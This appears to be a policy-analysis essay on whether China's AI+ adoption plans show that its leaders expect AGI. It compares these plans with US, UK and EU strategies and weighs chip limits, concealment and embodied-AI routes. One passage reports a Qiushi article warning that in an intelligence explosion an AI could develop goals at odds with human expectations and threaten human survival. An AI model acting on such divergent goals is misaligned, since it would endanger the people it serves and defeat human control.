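People often compare Chinese government documents with statements by American companies. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes this comparison in its title. Costigan, writing in DigiChina, also takes examples of American confidence from companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, and a month earlier Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted something equivalent within 12 to 24 months. But the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about AGI too, so it is fairer to compare the Chinese plans with other governments' plans.

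The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a month before the Opinion. The plan does not contain the term AGI. Three of its roughly thirty sections have "adoption" in their titles, covering the economy, the civilian government and the military. Much of the rest is about data centres, chips, exports and research. The White House promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", which is at least as grand as the State Council's "revolutionary leaps".

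The American plan doesn't use the term AGI, but The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes it as part of a strategy for AGI that assumes a decisive race with Beijing. The Chinese opinion doesn't use the term either, and other readers take it to show a lack of interest in AGI. Both conclusions probably depend heavily on what the readers already believed about the two countries.

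Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the American plan and China's Five-Year Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. The Americans want "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the Chinese planners write about storming fortified positions. He thinks the countries differ most on the role of the state. The White House mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to organise the supply of chips, computing power and data. A government that plans to do more itself has to give its officials more instructions, which could explain much of the Chinese detail on adoption, whatever either government expects of AI.

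Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the United States tends to define its competition with China as a race to AGI. That is true of many American companies and commentators, but cabinet members often talk about the competition without mentioning AGI. In clips that Brookings, a Washington think tank, played on a podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to keep the American lead in AI, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, pointed out that the administration often uses the race to justify producing more energy and regulating AI companies less.

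A better test is what the people who drafted the American plan believed about AGI. Dean Ball helped write it as a White House adviser. In a December 2025 podcast remark quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, he said that China "doesn't strike me as being that AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming, and that it could be dangerous if China became convinced of this late. Ball evidently takes AGI seriously, yet the plan he worked on doesn't mention it. The test is imperfect, because others in the administration were more sceptical. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong.

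The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 makes 50 recommendations, none of which is to build AGI. They cover computing power, data and skills, the use of AI in public services and business, and support for British AI companies. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the plan, had helped organise the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced AI, so he had certainly thought about how far the technology might go.

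The European Union is the most useful case because its most senior official said publicly what she expected. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected this in 2026. Five months later the Commission published its Apply AI Strategy, which is mainly about using AI in ten industries and the public sector. The strategy includes an initiative on frontier AI, but building AGI is not a stated goal. The Commission had mentioned AGI that April in the AI Continent Action Plan, when it was making the case for very large computing centres. Its emphasis on AGI therefore depended on whether it was writing about training models or adopting AI.

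These three cases are too few to prove much, and the line in von der Leyen's speech may not have been a considered forecast. But they make it hard to argue that a government that expected AGI would mention it in an adoption plan.

When American officials did worry about AGI, the effects showed up in security policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says this worry was part of why the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Someone who read only American plans for AI in schools and factories would have missed both.

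### Where genre stops explaining

Chinese official publications also discuss AGI more freely outside economic plans. In January 2025, seven months before the Opinion, the armed forces' newspaper *PLA Daily* published an article by Rong and Hu (2025). *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* discusses how AGI would change war. Its Chinese headline uses the Latin letters "AGI", which avoids the ambiguity of the official Chinese term.

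A stronger example appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article does not call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, nothing like this warning appears in the Opinion or the Plan, so someone who had read only those two documents would not have expected the Party's leading journal to print it soon afterward.

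Even when Chinese officials write about general AI, they mostly list ordinary uses. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to AGI. The believer points out that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives, which pool computing power and data for research on large models. The sceptic replies that the details are about healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars, and that the industry ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse. This emphasis on ordinary uses supports the sceptic's doubts, but it also supports the genre explanation. If officials write about hospitals even in a document on AGI, then a list of hospital uses is weak evidence of whether they expect AGI.

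The genre explanation fits the Opinion much better than it fits the Plan. The planners included a fusion reactor and a research station on the Moon, which no province can build by itself either. Leaders who thought AGI would arrive by 2030 and change everything could have added an AGI project to the same box, with milestones and a national laboratory, but the closest item there is the goal of a brain-inspired system.

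Xi's speeches are also a problem for the genre explanation, because he can discuss more than what a county can carry out. He had recently had "little to say about AGI" and wanted the technology industry to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to an August 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Has a Different Vision for AI. It Might Be Smarter*. The Washington think tank AEI finds the same emphasis among delegates to China's annual political meetings. In 2024 some of them cheered for an AGI "moonshot", but a year later most saw AGI as a distant goal, detached from the country's economic reality.

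This is better evidence for the tool reading than anything in the Opinion, but officials study Xi's published remarks for instructions just as they study plans, and delegates tend to repeat what they think the leadership wants to hear. Xi has also become more willing to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he asked for great attention to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Endogenous risks come from the technology itself rather than from its misuse.

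### Could the focus on applications be a smoke screen?

Julian Gewirtz, the former White House official whose suspicion of a smoke screen Sheehan takes seriously, said in August 2025 that Beijing sees AI "as something to take advantage of here and now", Newsmax (2025) reported. The remark supports the tool reading, but it is compatible with his suspicion, since he could be describing what Beijing emphasises while still wondering what it isn't saying.

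China's leaders would have a motive to hide an AGI programme. Worries about AGI had already contributed to American chip controls, and a public Chinese campaign for AGI would give Washington a reason to tighten them.

But publishing a plan that the leaders did not mean would undermine their real goal, because officials all over the country would act on it. If the leaders secretly wanted most of China's advanced chips to go to one AGI laboratory, officials who believed the Opinion would be buying the same chips for hospitals, courts and steelworks, and state banks would be lending to companies that needed more of them. The leaders would be competing with their own officials for the scarcest input, and they couldn't tell those officials why they should stop.

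This drawback applies only to a decoy. Leaders could sincerely want AI in every factory and not mention a secret AGI laboratory. In the Second World War, President Roosevelt publicly announced targets for aircraft and ships, and he meant them. His government also ran the Manhattan Project, which it hid from most of Congress. Officials in charge of aircraft production didn't need to know about the bomb to do their jobs, just as a Chinese mayor who promotes medical software doesn't need to know about a secret AGI laboratory.

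A very large programme would be hard to hide, however. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. A secret laboratory on the scale of the leading American ones would need a large share of that 10 percent, and Chinese companies that are already short of chips would notice. The government could have chips that outsiders haven't counted, but the most advanced chips come from few suppliers, and American officials watch those suppliers closely.

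Public tests give no sign of a hidden Chinese lead either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. She thinks many Americans still fear a secret Chinese advantage because they are anxious about losing and pick out evidence that confirms the fear. She is probably right about much of the American debate, but benchmarks can only test models that a laboratory makes available. Benchmarks may soon become less useful for detecting a hidden lead. ChinaTalk cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

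China also does some of its AGI work in the open. CSET says the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence "aims openly" at AGI and has recruited an elite team of scientists trained in China and the United States. CSET also argues elsewhere that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but has "by no means de-emphasized" state-sponsored work on AGI. A government that wanted to hide its interest in AGI would not have backed an institute with that name. It would also have kept general AI out of the Five-Year Plan, or at least stopped its news agency from translating the term as "artificial general intelligence".

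Beijing could still be hiding a moderately sized military programme or how much it spends on AGI. Neither would make the adoption plans insincere or show that leaders expect the work to succeed.

### Too few chips

A country with few advanced chips might focus on adoption even if its leaders were sure that AGI was coming. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts US computing capacity at about seven times China's, which agrees with Kahl's shares. The spending gap is also very large. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese developers instead compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, which Brookings attributes to both the industry's constraints and Beijing's policy.

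Suppose a Chinese leader expects an American company to build AGI in January 2030. The Freedom Frequency puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, so if that gap lasts, Chinese companies will have something similar by the autumn. The leader could spend a huge sum trying to shorten the wait, or he could spend it preparing factories and hospitals to use AGI as soon as it arrives. The second option is reasonable unless he thinks those nine months would be decisive, for example because the first country to have AGI could disable its rivals' weapons. If he chose the second option, he would publish plans much like the real ones, even though he fully expected AGI.

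The best reply is that China's leaders may want what they say they want. An article in the policy journal American Affairs argues that American readers should not dismiss the focus on open-source models and applications as "settling for less than the frontier", since the Chinese state may have chosen it sincerely. The preference for adoption also predates the chip shortage, so the shortage cannot be its only cause. The State Council published Internet+, its earlier push for adoption, in 2015, seven years before the main American chip controls.

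Adoption also uses chips. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, and needs 600,000 to train a frontier model and 700,000 to run agents for hundreds of millions of people. If the government promotes agents everywhere, it will have too few chips left to train the model. Its choice is therefore stronger evidence of its priorities than the same choice would be in a country with plenty of chips.

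The strength of this point depends on which chips adoption needs. A model that detects scratches on car doors can run on a cheap chip that would be useless for training a frontier model, but answering questions for hundreds of millions of chatbot users takes much better hardware. Schaefer's account of Beijing's effort to get more out of existing data centres suggests that officials see the chip shortage affecting ordinary use.

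Chips are the main physical limit on a larger AGI effort, since electricity is plentiful. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, according to The Freedom Frequency. Under the constraint explanation, national plans should shift towards frontier research if Chinese factories learn to make enough advanced chips or Washington lifts its export controls. Leaders who had doubted AGI all along would have less reason to make that shift.

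### How far should the documents change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability from new evidence, can show how much these explanations matter. The numbers here are invented. "Expecting AGI" means that the leadership thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2035, and "such documents" means plans that put adoption first and mention AGI in half a sentence at most.

Imagine 1,000 possible Chinese leaderships. Before reading anything, an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the real one expects AGI, so 300 of the 1,000 do and 700 do not. She thinks leaders who expect AGI would write such documents half the time, which makes 150 cases. Leaders who do not expect it would write them 90 percent of the time, which makes 630. The other 10 percent might mention AGI more prominently because it was fashionable, as Chinese policymakers once did with the metaverse. Altogether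 780 of the imaginary leaderships write such documents, and 150 of those expect AGI:

150 ÷ (150 + 630) = 19 percent

The documents have lowered her estimate from 30 percent to 19. That is a real change, but far from proof.

Now suppose that genre, concealment and the chip shortage persuade her that leaders who expect AGI would write such documents 85 percent of the time. The 150 cases become 255:

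255 ÷ (255 + 630) = 29 percent

Her estimate has barely moved from 30. Both calculations use the same documents and the same starting view. They differ only in how likely she thinks it is that leaders who expected AGI would have written those documents.

A figure near 85 percent seems reasonable for the Opinion, because the American, British and European plans show that governments can leave AGI out of their goals even when people near the top take it seriously. The figure for the Plan should be lower, because the planners included fusion and a Moon station. But it should not be very low, because they also mentioned general AI, and the chip shortage affected them too.

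An analyst would also be wrong to treat the Opinion, the Recommendations and the Plan as three independent pieces of evidence. They come from the same leadership within seven months, and the drafters of the Plan copied much of the Opinion almost word for word. If the leaders had decided for any reason not to discuss AGI in economic plans, all three documents would have been affected. Using the 50 percent figure for each would count the same evidence several times and lower her estimate from 30 percent to about 7.

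Her starting view can matter more than the documents:

| Chance that leaders expect AGI, before reading | After reading, if leaders who expect AGI write such documents 50% of the time | After reading, if they do so 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 30% | 19% | 29% |
| 60% | 45% | 59% |

A reader who starts out thinking there is a 60 percent chance that leaders expect AGI will still disagree with one who starts at 10 percent after both have read every page, even if both weigh the evidence correctly. This is probably one reason Johnson and Trivium China read the same texts and reach such different conclusions.

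A single text of another kind could change the estimate more than all the economic plans. Suppose the Party's theory journal had a 20 percent chance of printing a warning about an intelligence explosion if leaders expected AGI, and a 10 percent chance if they did not. An analyst who thought there was a 29 percent chance that leaders expected AGI would then raise that to about 45 percent after seeing the warning. The real effect should be smaller if the article reflects only its editors' views. The article is also better evidence of what leaders believed in November 2026 than of what they believed when the State Council approved the Opinion fifteen months earlier, because AI improved a great deal in between.

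## Could AI+ be a route to general AI?

Most of the argument so far relies on the assumption that using AI and building AGI compete for the same money, chips and people. But if using AI widely were also a way to build AGI, leaders who expected AGI might write a plan much like AI+, and using AI in factories, robots and clinics would be part of the effort to build it.

Johnson makes this case in the Jamestown article, published five weeks after the Opinion. He says Beijing's AI strategy rests on "two inseparable pillars", frontier breakthroughs and diffusion, which reinforce each other. In his account, diffusion brings in money and makes the Party look competent, while breakthroughs give China general models that no foreign government can cut off. He concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark".

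### Is "applied AGI" in the Opinion?

The word "effectively" matters because the State Council never mentions general AI in the Opinion. Johnson infers "applied AGI" from the adoption targets for smart terminals and agents, which he takes as a sign that Beijing considers frontier models central to economic change. But nobody has defined those targets, and a phone with a built-in assistant might count toward them.

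Two of his other examples have a similar problem. He writes that the operating logics of the Opinion's AI-native firms are "rooted in general intelligence", but the Opinion's phrase is only "based on AI". He also concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy because officials at a June 2025 industry ministry meeting discussed combining general large models with industry-specific ones. But Chinese companies already sell general large models, and the Plan's drafters kept them separate from general AI, as Zilan Qian also points out in ChinaTalk.

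Johnson has better evidence from local governments. In December 2023, more than 120 companies entered a contest in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general AI", and over 300 teams took part in a similar one in Anhui. Some winners could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. So officials connected general AI with ordinary industry, although the entrants were presumably using the models available at the time.

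The reinforcement Johnson describes is also mostly political and commercial. A government whose AI services are popular and profitable can more easily fund AGI research, but it could use the same money and goodwill for other large projects. For AI+ to be a route to AGI, and not just a way to fund one, using AI would have to make AI more capable.

Some prominent people in China speak of the two goals as separate. According to Qian, Gong Ke thinks delivering AI to everyone is more important than chasing the "grand narrative" of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, contrasts China's practical uses of AI with an American pursuit of AGI.

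### Data and money from users

The simplest way for AI adoption to improve AI is through customers. A bank pays a developer for an agent that answers complaints. The agent gets some wrong, and the bank's staff correct it. The developer uses the corrections and the bank's money to train a better model, which wins more customers. In China Daily's *Dual engines for AI-driven high-quality growth* (2026), Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, describes a "flywheel" of this sort, in which AI gives new industries their basic capabilities and the growth of those industries speeds up technological breakthroughs.

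Official texts contain much of this idea. The Opinion's section on science says that demand for new applications should prompt breakthroughs in science and technology. The Plan is more direct. Right after its clause on general AI, it calls for using valuable applications to drive "model deployment and iterative improvement" (ChinaTalk's translation). Use is clearly meant to improve models, but that sentence is about general-purpose and industry models, and the Plan doesn't say that improving them will lead to general AI.

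AI+ might not lead to general AI. A model trained on a million steel furnace records would learn a lot about furnaces but very little about contract law. Some researchers hope that enough separate skills will add up to general ability, but China's planners could simply want a better furnace model.

The government's enthusiasm for open-source models also weakens the flywheel. If a steelworks downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may get neither money nor data. Open-source models probably help AI spread faster, but they bring less money and data to the companies that would have to build AGI.

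### Learning from the physical world

A more ambitious theory is that general intelligence needs a body. Language models learn from text, which is a second-hand account of the world. A robot can also learn from the results of its own actions. Suppose its world model predicts that a cup will slide when pushed, but the cup tips over. The robot can use that error to correct its model before the next push, without anyone having to write down what happened. Zhang Peng, who runs the AI developer Z.ai, describes a "closed loop" like this in a remark that ChinaTalk quotes. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, says that existing data can only contain what people have already expressed, while a system acting in the world can keep collecting more.

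Robots can also share what they learn. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the city of Beijing aims to have about 10,000 robots with embodied AI in use under a plan for 2025–2027. If each robot tried one task a minute for ten hours a day, they would make 6 million attempts a day. But if most of the robots were fitting the same car door, they would learn almost nothing from the last million attempts.

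This theory suits China, which has many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian suspects that this is part of its appeal, and thinks American laboratories also favour a theory that suits their strengths. Outside analysts are cautious about whether it leads to AGI. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that leadership in this field could "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI. MERICS lists "possibly" AGI among the benefits that Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI.

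### What CSET found

The most detailed evidence that Chinese scientists take this theory seriously comes from *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It uses leading scientists' public statements and research, along with government announcements, to examine what these scientists think is wrong with language models as a path to general AI and what China is doing about it. The paper finds that China invests in language models, as the United States does, but also pursues other paths, including brain-inspired ones.

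In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues followed this with a study of embodied AI. They compiled a timeline of policies, a sample of scientists' statements, a list of research centres and a count of academic papers. They concluded that influential scientists and policymakers in China see no contradiction between practical applications and AGI, and that there is "broad consensus" among scientists on the importance of embodiment.

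The statements support this only in part. Six of the ten that the study lists mention AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University says embodied intelligence will push AI to the level of AGI, and Lu Cewu and Wang He consider large models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck to reaching it. But two of the statements don't imply any view about AGI. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist, expects humanoid robots to be the most active field for the next five to ten years, and Tan Tieniu calls embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably.

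Qian sees less agreement and writes that China has "no single consensus path". DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central. The computer scientist Andrew Yao calls embodied AI crucial but thinks large models will remain the foundation. Zhang Bo himself puts embodied AI last in a sequence, after language models that talk to people and agents that act in virtual worlds.

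Hannas and colleagues searched CSET's own collection and CNKI, a Chinese database, for papers on embodied AI by authors in China between January 2022 and September 2025. The number of papers began to rise steadily in 2023 and peaked in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua had 43 papers and Peking University 26, and the top 12 institutions had about 200 in total, which isn't many for nearly four years. The count shows growing interest in embodied AI, but it gives a paper on gripping strawberries the same weight as one on general intelligence. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older survey, sorted brain-inspired research into a dozen categories, such as embodiment and self-awareness. Sorting the new papers in a similar way would show how many are relevant to AGI.

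The researchers acknowledge the main gap, which is that embodiment will not lead to AGI automatically and much of this research may just produce more useful robots. Hannas finds the theory convincing. In July 2025 he told The Washington Times (2025) that AI equal to people would have to be embodied "sooner or later", and added, "China gets this." The quotations in the paper are real, but a more sceptical author might have chosen different ones.

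### Where officials make the connection

Some local governments explicitly connect robots with general AI. In its 2023 measures on general AI, the city of Beijing named embodied and brain-like intelligence as new paths to explore. Shanghai's list of AGI tasks for 2025 begins with computing infrastructure for training embodied AI. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide for grading embodied intelligence. Hannas and colleagues report that its highest grade is AGI.

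National planners, however, don't say that embodied AI leads to general AI. They name the two in the same sentence of the Plan, but elsewhere in it they treat robots as a new industry. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that AI was moving from the "digital world" to the "physical world", Economic Daily reported. He said this while calling AI a new engine of economic growth. Qian thinks the state probably supports embodied AI because the workforce is shrinking.

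She also argues that scientists who want AGI are gaining influence. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, thinks an AGI must be able to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change. The leadership has therefore listened to someone who holds the embodied view, though his public remarks may not match what he told the Politburo. Qian also thinks the Plan's call to develop general and specialised models together resembles a theory of AGI that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed in 2024. That link is doubtful, because the industry ministry used similar words at its June 2025 meeting on manufacturing, and the planners could have taken the idea from there.

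Brain-inspired research has much less to do with AI+. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists three paths to AGI: models trained with large amounts of data and computing power, embodied models, and emulation of the brain. Customers and factories could supply data for the first two, but a steelworks that buys an AI agent does nothing to help a neuroscientist map nerve cells. The Plan's goal of a brain-inspired general intelligence system is therefore better evidence that leaders are interested in general AI than that they plan to reach it through AI+.

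### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also help researchers build better AI. A model might find a faster way to train its successor, which would then be better at finding the next improvement. Many people at American laboratories expect this process, called recursive self-improvement, to lead to AGI.

The State Council wants AI to speed up science, but in the Opinion's section on science it doesn't ask anyone to use AI to improve AI. Outside analysts have to infer that step, but the inference is small, since a tool that speeds up science in general would probably help computer scientists too.

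Chinese laboratories are already taking that step. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, according to ChinaTalk. The institute also collects records of agents at work and feeds them back into training. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring mainly about business, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. These are the developers' own claims, and the new designs may not be useful in large models.

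Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. The Shanghai institute instead presented its work in terms of agents and the AI+ adoption targets. Qian says state-backed laboratories interpret AI+ creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. If so, AI+ could help China towards AGI without any planner intending it. For example, an official who wants more agents in industry might approve a project on agents, and the scientists might use the money to study how a system can improve itself.

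### Zhu Songchun presents AI+

In October 2026 the *People's Daily* had Zhu Songchun, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, present AI+ to the public. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) includes his three examples. A neighbourhood committee in Chongqing has an AI assistant that answers residents' requests day and night. An asphalt factory in Shandong uses a model to adjust its equipment, which has cut manual operations in the control room by more than 80 percent. A Chinese weather warning system is available in over 50 countries.

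General AI appears in this account only in the name of Zhu's institute. He came closest to explaining how AI+ could lead to it when he said that combining AI with industry turns "human production experience into reusable model capabilities". Workers at the asphalt factory used to check equipment by listening, touching and smelling, and a model can now do some of that work. But Zhu said the purpose was to free people from repetitive tasks, and he didn't suggest that the model would become more general. He also said AI+ would profoundly transform several things, including "technological pathways". The phrase on the newspaper's Chinese website, 技术路线, can refer to rival approaches to AI, so he may have been thinking of his own approach.

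He had been much less restrained in a June 2026 speech, which China Science Daily published. He said the arrival of general agents on a large scale would change society more deeply than any previous technological revolution. He warned that agents could replace both assembly-line workers and clerks, whereas in October he said AI in industry was "not about replacing people with machines".

In the June speech, Zhu mostly described general AI leading to applications. He said Tong Tong, his institute's virtual child, had reached the level of a five- or six-year-old. The institute then used Tong Tong's technology to make a "brain" for robots, as well as agents for more than 20 fields, including elder care and education. But he described the robot brain as moving AGI research from "virtual dialogue" to "embodied interaction", so he presumably also expects to learn something from the robots.

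But his theory of intelligence gives AI+ a fairly small role. In an interview for *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he urged China to explore several paths to general AI at once, such as modelling human cognition and learning from "small data". A child can learn what a cup is from a few examples, and a system that learned this way would not need records from ten thousand factories.

In one project, application and AGI research overlap. Zhu's institute has built a "large social simulator", which models a real urban area using data on about a million people. He says it has already helped with traffic jams and emergency evacuations. He also considers it progress in general AI, from a single agent to a society of agents. The government is introducing such a simulator in Wuhan, and Hannas and colleagues say it is meant to achieve AGI while improving production and social life. An earlier report, CSET's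 *Wuhan's AI Development*, says outright that China's national government shares the goal of AGI, but a simulator in one city is far too little evidence to establish that.

People who take AGI seriously can explain AI+ without mentioning it, so silence about AGI doesn't necessarily show that leaders don't expect it. Zhu has worked on AGI for years, yet he explained AI+ in the Party's main newspaper without discussing AGI. Zhang Yaqin gave a speech on AGI in 2025, but when he explained the Opinion that August, he and Huo didn't present AI+ as a step towards AGI either. Zhu and Zhang are scientists rather than leaders, though, and the newspaper may have set the topic.

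### Signs that planners intend it

If planners wanted AI+ to produce AGI rather than only raise productivity, they would make some different choices. A car company might want 1,000 robots to fit doors, while an AGI researcher would rather have them do 1,000 different jobs, including unprofitable ones, and record every failure. Local governments already pay for sites where hundreds of robots practise real tasks, according to ChinaTalk, and Wuhan is getting what its backers call the country's largest centre for collecting robot data. These projects fit the AGI theory, but a company that hopes to sell household robots also needs them to practise varied tasks.

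How the data is used would be more informative. If Beijing required factories to share their robots' records with laboratories working on general AI, that rule would be hard to explain as a way to make more cars. The tests officials use would also be informative. They now mostly count agents, models and datasets. If they began to choose AI+ projects by whether a system could do jobs it had never trained for, they would be paying for generality itself. The grading guide with AGI at the top could be used for such tests, but there is no sign that the NDRC uses it to choose AI+ projects.

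In October 2025, Johnson predicted that Beijing would set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the deployment of agents, and this prediction can help test his view. Three months later, the manufacturing plan set a goal of 1,000 industrial agents. A national target for model capability would be much stronger support, but the Five-Year Plan's main indicators don't include one.
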